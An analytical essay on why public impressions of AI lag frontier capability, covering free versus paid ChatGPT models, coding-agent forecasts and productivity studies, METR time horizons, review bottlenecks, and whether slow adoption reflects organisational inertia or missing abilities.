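Suppose that, of 100 tasks people might bring to an AI, a company's best model can do 90 and its free default can do 50. The company then upgrades the default to a model that can do 70. Free users see a large improvement, because 20 of the 50 tasks that used to fail now succeed. The best model still does 90, so the frontier hasn't moved. If the company had instead improved its best model from 90 to 98 and left the default alone, the frontier would have advanced without free users seeing any change.

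In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 Luna as the free default. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports results from an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions. For every 100 answers containing a factual error from the old default, Luna gave about 38, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for Plus and Pro subscribers, gave 32. On this test, free users got most of the improvement in one step, from a family of models that was already several weeks old.

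Paying users had better models throughout 2026:

| 2026 | Free default in ordinary chats | Available to paying users |
|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 |
| July | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| August | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| October | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol, or GPT-6 Astra with the "Pro" reasoning option |

The May row comes from NDTV, the July row from Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) and the October row from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). MacRumors (2026) reports that on 23 November OpenAI brought a version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT's ordinary chats. Free users usually wait only weeks longer for a new generation, but they get its smallest model.

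The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* complained in August that free users no longer had access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models. The new Think button lets Luna reason for longer but doesn't switch to a stronger model. OpenAI objected that free users weren't being restricted to a weaker experience, because Luna was better than the model it replaced. Both are right, because in the terms of the invented example, OpenAI was comparing the free default's 70 with its earlier 50, while The Decoder was comparing the 70 with the 90. The Decoder also thinks many people assume that "ChatGPT is ChatGPT" and so don't know there is a difference.

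Even with the best model, people may notice little improvement on tasks that older models already handled passably. To demonstrate the updated Sol, OpenAI asked whether someone could cycle from San Francisco's Mission district to Ocean Beach after work without getting soaked. The old free default's answer was yes, with a list of notes on wind, temperature and coastal mist. Sol's answer was also yes, but it was shorter and mentioned the headwind first. Sol's answer is better, but either would have kept a cyclist dry, and readers couldn't tell from them that one model is far better at mathematics.

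Sometimes an impressive-looking feature runs on an old model. In April 2026, Willison (2026) found that ChatGPT's voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, which pointed to a model from the time of GPT-4o. He thought people would naturally assume that an AI they could talk to was the smartest one, but anyone who formed an opinion of AI by talking to ChatGPT that spring was judging a model roughly two years old. OpenAI has since replaced that model, and voice mode has run on GPT-Live-1.1 since October. About 250 million people a week now speak to ChatGPT, including those who only dictate, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with the product's lead.

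Other capabilities reach the public late or only in part. OpenAI's release notes describe "dots", agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and keep working between conversations. OpenAI released them in late September to some Pro and business subscribers, but at launch excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, requires OpenAI's approval. The frontier can also lie entirely outside the products and advance without any change in how people use them. Friar reported in September that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years.

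### Two groups talking past each other

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, posted an explanation of why people disagree so sharply about how good AI is. Many people had formed their view of AI by trying the free version of ChatGPT the year before, or by laughing at clips of its voice mode failing at simple questions. Others paid for the newest models and used them professionally, in coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, for programming, mathematics or research. Willison quotes Karpathy's conclusion that both groups' experiences are accurate. The voice mode will "fumble the dumbest questions", while the best Codex model will spend an hour coherently restructuring an entire code base.

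Paying is not enough to move someone from one group to the other. In Karpathy's account, the recent gains are concentrated in technical work, so a subscriber on the $200 plan who mostly wants searches, writing help and advice would miss the most dramatic ones. One reason he gives is that developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best when a computer can check success automatically, as it can by running a program's tests but can't for the quality of a condolence letter. His other reason is that businesses pay well for technical work, so AI companies put more of their people on it.

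Household accounts lie in between. A computer can check that the totals match the bank's closing balance, but it can't as easily check whether travel insurance belongs under "holidays" or "insurance". If Karpathy is right, models should improve faster at adding up the totals than at sorting the expenses.

To apply his account to the invented example, suppose 50 of the 100 tasks are technical and 50 are everyday ones. The best model does all 50 technical tasks and 40 of the everyday ones, and the original free default does 15 and 35. A programmer who compares the two models finds a gap of 35 tasks, while someone who wants help with a cover letter or a fussy toddler finds a gap of 5. Both are right about their own half of the list, but would be wrong to assume that the other half shows the same gap.

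The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* connects the post with Karpathy's earlier argument that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to automate. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* similarly says that agents took hold in software before other office work because code gives them clear context and tests make their output easier to check. It adds that progress in coding helps speed up AI research. OpenAI also thinks other office work is now catching up. Between February and the summer, weekly Codex users at its business customers grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales, against fivefold in engineering. Multiples like these are easy to reach from a very small start, and they don't show how many lawyers use Codex or how well it works for them.

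Karpathy's post is often a good explanation of why two people disagree, but it doesn't make the programmers' view the right one for judging AGI. Programmers see frontier models at work in the area where they are most advanced, while most definitions of AGI require breadth. The other group judges breadth using a model that isn't at the frontier. Being impressed by a coding agent is also different from getting more done with one, which researchers have measured separately.

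### How many people are in each group

Karpathy gave no numbers, and the available figures only roughly match his two groups. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million of them pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relayed a Bloomberg report on 3 December 2026. About one user in twelve therefore pays.

That share has recently been rising, after falling from about 5.5% in January 2024 to 4% in April 2025, according to figures in Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. Epoch AI reasonably concluded at the time that the fraction of users on the best models was probably shrinking. By February 2026, according to DoNews, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and 50 million individual subscribers (between 5% and 6%), plus about 9 million paying business users. The share is now around 8%, although that figure may include business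 users. Epoch AI also found that customers who paid for Anthropic's models by the token shifted nearly all their use to the newest model within two months, whereas ChatGPT users who didn't pay were mainly on free models such as GPT-4o, which usually fell far short of the best.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) shows what people on individual plans use ChatGPT for. OpenAI has software classify a million messages a month from adult users. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through all the files and found large changes over 27 months:

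| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health questions | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

On these figures, fewer than one message in twenty falls in the areas where Karpathy says the models have improved most. The falling share doesn't show that people are abandoning AI for technical work, because the data leave out Codex and business accounts, and much of that work was moving to coding agents over the same period. The share can also fall while the number of technical messages rises, if other uses grow faster. But in the ordinary chat window, where most people encounter AI, they see less and less of what the best models do well.

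Personal use was growing faster than work use before coding agents took off. *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that Chatterji and academic colleagues found the share of consumer messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. By September 2026 it was about 68%, so work use may have recovered a little. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) finds that people are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT carry out a task or produce something. Outside work, they mostly ask for information and explanations. These requests matter to the people who make them, and some of the health questions must matter enormously, but a much weaker model could also have answered most of them, or at least seemed to.

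Polls show AI use spreading, but at different rates. Epoch AI cites a Gallup poll in which the share of people using AI at least a few times a week rose from 11% in 2023 to 19% in June 2025, and Pew Research Center surveys in which the frequency of use barely changed between 2022 and 2024. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* reports that 54% of American adults used AI in January 2026, up ten points in a single month. A jump that large may reflect the survey's methods as much as a real change in use. Frequency of use also doesn't distinguish Karpathy's two groups, because a person who uses AI every day may be asking Luna what to do with leftover rice or having an agent rewrite a company's software overnight.

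## What was forecast for coding agents and what has been measured

Karpathy's two groups disagree most about software. Their impressions are also easiest to check there, because programmers keep detailed records of who changed what and when. If coding agents are as good as their keenest users believe, some of the benefit should eventually reach people who have never written code.

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Six months later, sceptics estimated that AI was writing closer to 40% of all new code. In February 2026, Amodei said in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers.

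Whether Amodei was right depends on whose code is counted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that labels its AI-written pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that other programmers can review before they join the shared code. The labelled share rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026, seven months after Amodei's deadline. Elsewhere the known shares are much lower. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests in the public AI projects of 224 organisations. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that by early 2026 Claude Code had signed just over 5% of public changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The last two figures are minimums, since programmers often submit an AI's work under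 their own names.

The forecast therefore came true at some companies, late in at least one case, but was almost certainly wrong about code in general. It was also as much about adoption as about ability.

### Amodei's ladder

Amodei told Patel that 90% of lines was "a very weak criterion", and that people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would soon need 90% fewer engineers. He described a series of milestones:

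1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up systems, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does all the tasks that software engineers do today.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

He expects the fifth to happen eventually, but not as an automatic result of the fourth, because engineers could move to new and higher-level work.

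Suppose an engineer at the bank from the household accounts example works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them writing code. If AI writes 90% of the lines and saves 9 of those hours, the same work takes 31 hours, so she can do 29% more in a week. If AI writes every line, she can do 33% more. The general rule, known as Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

where p is the share of the time that AI affects and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Here p is 0.25 and s is 10, which gives 1.29. Even that assumes she trusts the code. If she spends 5 hours a week checking it, the gain falls to 11%.

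The third milestone is just as ambiguous. If her week consists of twenty tasks and AI can do eighteen of them, AI has reached 90%. But the other two might be deciding how the accounts tool should handle missing receipts and persuading the bank's lawyers to approve it, and these might take 15 hours of her 40-hour week. She could then do about 2.7 times as much as before. If the bank responded by ordering three times as much software, it would need slightly more engineers than it has now.

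According to Amodei, Anthropic had passed the first milestone by February 2026, and some of its engineers wrote no code. Yet he put the overall speed-up from coding models at only 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. Patel made the same point with compilers, which turn a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. Compilers have written all of those instructions for decades, and there are still plenty of programmers.

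### How long a task an agent can finish

The best evidence on the third and fourth milestones comes from METR's time horizons. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do a task and records how long they take when they succeed. It runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time people need, the agent's chance of success is

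P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and b at 1, the agent would have an 80% chance on a three-hour task and a 25% chance on one of 36 hours.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

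| Model | Released | Length of task, in human time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The two Opus figures come from Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026 she guessed that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative. The Astra figure comes from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the length of tasks is still doubling about every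 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, Astra reached the upper end of Cotra's range months before the end of the year, although METR had added longer tasks by then. Cotra underestimated how fast the models themselves would improve, whereas Amodei's forecast was about people handing over their code, which most did later than he expected.

No single horizon estimate is very reliable. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are scarce, and the human times for them are often guesses. When METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In March, METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The trend is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,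 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. So raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

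A week-long horizon still falls well short of Amodei's third milestone. METR's tasks are self-contained, and most have answers that a computer can check. The people METR times are also new to each task, so they are more like a freelancer on the first day than an engineer who knows the bank's systems. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. The November update added tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks differ from a bank engineer's usual work, but a large part of that work also depends on judgment, such as deciding what is worth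 building and whether a colleague's design makes sense.

### Whether programmers get more done

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took about 20% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind the models of late 2026, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. Their mistake about their own speed is more relevant today, because they were experts judging their own work on familiar projects.

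METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why METR considers the data unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which can make the measured benefit too small. Suppose AI would save six of ten developers 30% of their time and save the other four nothing, for an average of 18%. If four of the six who benefit refuse to take part, the average saving in the trial is only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who applied, and it couldn't reliably measure time for people who ran several agents at once. The refusals show that developers had come to value AI, but they don't measure how much time it saved, which developers had misjudged in the first trial.

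METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. This was a pilot on one task, and it compared two models rather than work with and without AI. But it suggests that, for some work, a few months' progress in models can nearly halve the time a person needs.

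A much larger study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers in an ordinary workplace from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI may not have caused all of that. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, subtracted the change among the developer's colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same, and found an increase of roughly 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached users and non-users alike, so it might have come from automatic reviewers, better models or something unrelated to AI. Developers also chose when to start using AI. Two other statistical methods gave smaller effects,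 neither significant at the usual 5% level, but He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

Engineers don't seem to have raised the number of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller ones, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in the number of pull requests. Nobody measured what the added code was worth.

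This company had come close to Amodei's first milestone, measured in pull requests instead of lines of code, and its engineers produced about twice as much. Conditions were nearly ideal, because the company had many new projects and didn't limit spending on AI tools. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the second estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. This difference may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, had done so badly.

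The two large studies differ on why the gains grew, which matters for OpenAI's claim that better use will count as much as better models. At a single company, He and colleagues found that output rose with the amount of AI-written code a developer had accumulated, and that AI users gained no more than non-users after any of three model releases. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and concluded that the growing effect of coding agents came mainly from better models, not from practice. The single-company evidence is weaker on this point because productive developers accumulate more AI-written code whether or not practice helps them, and because only 36 developers there still worked without AI after the last release, too few for a precise comparison.

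### From code to something the public notices

The bank's engineer might get an agent to add foreign-currency payments to the accounts tool, and the agent might write the code in an afternoon. A colleague still has to read it, and the bank has to test it on awkward cases, such as a refund paid at a different exchange rate. The change then waits for the next app release. Before using the feature, a customer has to discover it and need it. If writing the code used to take two weeks and everything else took ten, the customer now waits a little over ten weeks instead of twelve.

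Demirer and colleagues measured this loss. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing AI users with people who were also using AI on the quiet. They estimated separate effects for autocomplete, for agents that work alongside a programmer and for agents that work alone, then added them up:

| What they counted | Level with all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
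|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The 180% rise in coding activity is in commits, and the 30% rise is in releases. Agents that work alone can't publish a release themselves, so the 30% figure reflects only the other two kinds of tool. Agents tend to write long-winded code, which may explain part of the steep drop after the first row. It wouldn't explain the later drops, though, and the effects of autocomplete shrink in much the same way even though programmers accept or reject each suggestion. Developers who took up Docker, a popular tool without AI, made only 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% for those who took up agents that work alongside a programmer. This suggests that the rise in commits isn't just a result of keen programmers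 adopting new tools when they are busiest.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines what arrives from the previous stage with human effort. With the values that best fit autocomplete, the formula for each stage comes to

Y = (0.75 × X⁻³ + 0.25 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount arriving, H is the human effort at that stage and Y is what passes to the next, each relative to its level before AI. If X triples and H stays at 1, Y rises by 53%. If X becomes unlimited, Y rises by only 59%, because people still have to do their part. Real agents do better than this, since they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests, so the bottleneck can move as agents improve.

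The queue is easiest to see in code review. At the company with the doubling target, pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a person's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automatic review rose from 19% to 84%. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck across 718 firms. Agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often led to revisions. The gains didn't fully show up in the firms' output or employment, so Amodei's fifth milestone still looks distant.

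*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also found less human review in public AI projects where there were more signs of automation. A company can clear its review queue by letting machines approve more changes, but then how fast it can release code depends partly on how much it is willing to trust code that no person has read.

### More apps, fewer faults, cheaper software

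In the February interview, Patel asked where the "renaissance of software" was if agents were so productive. Part of it had already begun in the app stores. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New Android apps, after years of decline, rose from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

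The rise in iPhone apps is larger than the 30% rise in releases among established developers. One likely reason is that people who could not or would not have published apps before are now doing so with AI.

Hardly anyone seems to be using the additional apps. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the total was flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Among Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

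The new apps might be poor, or they might be good but hard to find among so many others. The data don't show which. Demirer and colleagues argue that the figures rule out a benefit from apps that suit a few people especially well, but this seems too strong, because an app can have many satisfied users and fewer than ten ratings, and three months is a short time to find an audience. App store figures also leave out unpublished software. Someone who has an agent write a small program to sort their bank statements may save hours every year without adding a download. Most software that companies write for themselves also adds no downloads.

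There is much less evidence about faults. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, even as people reviewed less of the code. Customers could still get more faults, because a company that ships twice as many changes with the same chance of a fault in each ships twice as many faults. Developers there made about 2.6 times as many bug fixes once they used AI heavily. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones, and they had no data on outages or on problems that customers noticed.

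None of these studies tracks what people pay for software. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while output per developer rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, so the tool cost per pull request went up more than tenfold. That could still be cheap compared with an engineer's salary. But whether customers pay less depends on competition, and many of the apps they use are already free. The first people to save money may be those who stop buying software because an agent can write what they need.

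### What small visible changes can show about capability

The formula from Demirer and colleagues also shows why finished software is a poor guide to how good coding models are. If AI helped only with writing code, and human effort at every later stage stayed the same, tripling the amount of code would raise releases by 9.0%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise them by 9.5%. Someone who saw only the releases could hardly tell a model that tripled the amount of code from one that supplied an unlimited amount. A bank customer whose app looked the same in 2026 as in 2025 would know even less, because new features might still be waiting for a tester.

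Programmers work more closely with the models than the public does, but they see them used for writing code, the stage of development where the gain is largest. An engineer who gets 17 times as many lines of code has good reason to be impressed, but may still misjudge how much sooner the product will be finished. METR's first trial showed that even experienced programmers can think AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down. METR's tasks measure frontier capability more directly than programmers' enthusiasm or the public's indifference, though mainly for self-contained work with answers that are easy to check.

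A sudden surge in good software that people used would be far more informative than its absence. Agents that could do every task on Amodei's fourth milestone would also review, test and release the code they wrote, which would remove much of the delay before it reached customers. Companies might be slow to let them, so the lack of a surge is only weak evidence that agents can't do the work. If a surge came while the number of engineers stayed about the same, it would be hard to explain without much more capable AI.

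## Whether limited use shows slow diffusion or missing capability

AI has changed software more than most other work. Two common explanations are that organisations are slow to adopt something that already works, and that models lack abilities the other work requires. Low use is a reasonable guide to how far AI is from AGI if abilities are missing, but poor evidence if organisations are slow.

### Patel's argument

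Dwarkesh Patel thinks abilities are missing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he calls slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that "lack the capabilities necessary for broad economic value". His argument has five steps:

1. An AI with a human worker's abilities would be easier for a firm to take on than a person.
2. Firms take on people all the time.
3. So such an AI would spread through the economy very quickly.
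4. AI has not spread like that.
5. So today's models lack a human worker's abilities.

Patel supports the first step by comparing an AI with a new employee. The AI could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes and absorb what its other copies had learned. Hiring people also resembles what economists call a lemons market, because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones and mistakes are expensive. A firm that had vetted one copy of an AI could have as many more copies as it liked.

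Patel's evidence for the fourth step is revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he thinks firms would spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. In December 2025, he estimated that AI companies' revenue was about a ten-thousandth of what it would be if AI could do that work.

Patel also quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who answers the point about slow technologies by comparing AGI to immigrants. Byrnes argues that highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to join the economy straight away, and that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. Employers don't redesign an office around an immigrant accountant, because she finds an opening, works out what she doesn't know and asks when she gets stuck.

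The comparison depends on thinking of AGI as a worker rather than equipment. *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* defends that view. It defines AGI as a system that can do by itself what ambitious adults do, such as founding a company or learning a new skill, and it ridicules the idea that a current language model could run a company for years. The essay argues that AGI would find its own uses, whereas economists tend to class AI as capital, like a moulding machine that someone has to find a use for.

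Immigrants are an imperfect example, though. When a commenter on the 2024 essay *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* made the same comparison, another asked whether the median immigrant really integrates within months. Immigrants can find odd jobs quickly, but hardly any are soon running an important desk at an investment bank. Skilled immigrants also often can't use their skills. A surgeon who drives a taxi for three years while waiting for a licence is no worse at surgery than a licensed colleague, so it would be wrong to judge her skill by her job. Byrnes could fairly reply that she found the taxi job without help, which a language model can't do.

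Patel also defends moving the goalposts, as he did when he concluded from low revenue that his old idea of AGI was too narrow. He expects to do so again in 2030, when he thinks models will earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year but still not have automated all knowledge work. This is a sensible way to treat a failed prediction, because he keeps the same final test, automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and revises only his view of what passing it requires. But the defence doesn't independently support his argument. If revenue is low because firms are slow to adopt AI, it isn't evidence that his old idea was wrong.

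How much low use proves depends on how soon a fully capable AI would have spread. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a new model has a human worker's abilities, and a year later few firms use it. They believe that a model with those abilities would have had a 20% chance of such a slow start, and a model without them a 95% chance. The probability that the model has the abilities is then

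0.5 × 0.20 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 17%

Someone else may think even a fully capable model had a 95% chance of a slow start, because new technologies take decades to spread. For them, the probability that the model is fully capable stays at 50%, and a year of low use is not evidence either way. Most of the replies to Patel are therefore about how easy it is to adopt an AI.

### Obstacles inside the firm

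Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei in their February 2026 interview, and Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code. It is easy to set up, and he sees no reason why a developer at a large company shouldn't adopt it as soon as one at a start-up. Yet start-ups adopt such products many months before a large company that sells food, for example. He said the large company's lawyers have to approve the product, and it has to pass security and compliance checks. Leaders who don't follow AI closely have to decide that it is worth $50 million, then explain it to managers two levels down and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. An old program that checks code before release may also need rewriting, which the model can do once someone tells it to.

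This is good evidence of slow diffusion, because both companies can buy the same product with the same model. It is not conclusive, because large companies also tend to have older software, and He and colleagues found that AI raised output much less in older projects. Start-ups may adopt Claude Code sooner partly because it is more useful to them.

Will Larson, whom Willison quotes on adopting AI at the company Imprint, gives another reason why company size matters. In his experience, adoption requires knowledge of the problem, experience with AI tools and the ability to fix ordinary IT issues. One person at a young company may have all three, whereas a large company needs three departments to cooperate.

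Ethan Mollick's *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* focuses on "garbage can" organisations, where much depends on unwritten rules, undocumented processes and knowledge that exists nowhere else. Mollick notes that 43% of American workers had used AI at work, but mostly informally, to solve their own problems. A worker who uses a chatbot this way supplies the unwritten knowledge herself, but a company that wants AI to run the whole process has to supply it some other way.

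But a new employee has the same problem. Within six months, a good bookkeeper has learned that the florist's cash withdrawals are wages and that the bakery always sends its receipts late, although nobody has written this down. If an AI can't learn such things on the job, then both explanations are correct, because the firm's habits are slowing diffusion and the AI lacks an ability that human workers have.

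Patel builds his own AI tools for his podcast, so he faces few organisational obstacles, such as waiting months for a procurement department. Yet after years of building these tools, he still hires people for tasks like choosing the best clips from a transcript. He rates models about seven out of ten at these tasks, but says he can't coach them to improve as he would an employee.

Amodei partly agreed. He said models were not yet reliable enough at using a computer, and that this missing ability was one of the things "actually blocking deployment". But he didn't think coding agents were held back much by being unable to learn on the job, because an agent can read a whole code base and take in at once what a new engineer might need six months to learn. Patel replied that programming is unusual because so much of its knowledge is written down. If he is right, Mollick's unwritten rules help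 explain why agents were adopted first in software.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the first step of Patel's argument most directly. They write in *AGI is not a milestone* that they are "extremely skeptical" that agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers. They expect AI, like electricity, computing and the internet, to need decades of complementary innovations, such as new products and new ways of organising work.

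One of their examples fits Patel's view just as well. They observed in 2025 that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, a task people find trivial, and took this to show that AI becomes useful one field at a time. But an AI with a person's abilities wouldn't need a special product to book a train. They also say the capable system they imagine could not learn new skills from experience without further training, and learning from experience is the ability Patel considers missing.

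### Two exponentials

Amodei describes two linked exponentials, in which the capability of models grows very fast and their diffusion through the economy follows, also very fast but with a delay. He rejects both the view that AI will take forever to spread and the view that its effects will be instant. As evidence, he cites Anthropic's revenue, which grew about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

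With growth this fast, a short delay produces a large gap. Let potential revenue be what customers would spend if they had already fully adapted to today's models. If it grows by a factor of g each year and actual revenue follows L years behind, then

potential revenue / actual revenue = g^L

If potential revenue grows tenfold a year (g = 10) and actual revenue follows it with a one-year delay, actual revenue is always a tenth of its potential. With a two-year delay, which would be very short for a new technology, it is always a hundredth. Actual revenue also grows tenfold a year in both cases, but it never catches up.

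Patel compared actual revenue with the revenue from AI that could fully replace knowledge workers. His shortfall is therefore the product of two gaps, one due to delay and one due to missing ability. As an illustration, suppose the total shortfall is a factor of 1,000. A delay of one to two years would account for a factor of 10 to 100, and missing ability would account for the rest, also a factor of 10 to 100. Slow diffusion can thus be important without being the whole explanation.

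Amodei would probably accept that. When Patel complained of people who say "we're basically at AGI" and only diffusion is lacking, Amodei replied, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." He prefers the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a large population of AIs as able as Nobel Prize winners, and he said that if one existed, everyone in Washington would know. Like Patel, he inferred from the lack of obvious effects that the most powerful AI doesn't exist yet. They disagree about how long the effects would take to appear and why today's models aren't used more.

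Amodei guessed that after such AI existed, trillions of dollars in revenue might take one or two years to arrive, and at the very most five. Anthropic has to reserve computing power a year or two ahead, and Amodei said it would go bankrupt if it bought enough for $1 trillion of annual revenue and earned only $800 billion. Because of the uncertainty about timing, it bought less, and so stood to lose sales if customers adopted AI quickly. This makes his talk of diffusion harder to dismiss as an excuse.

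### Steam engines and electric motors

The usual historical case for slow diffusion is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in a 1990 article. In 1900, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work. Doing so often required a new building, and owners of serviceable old factories had little reason to pay for one.

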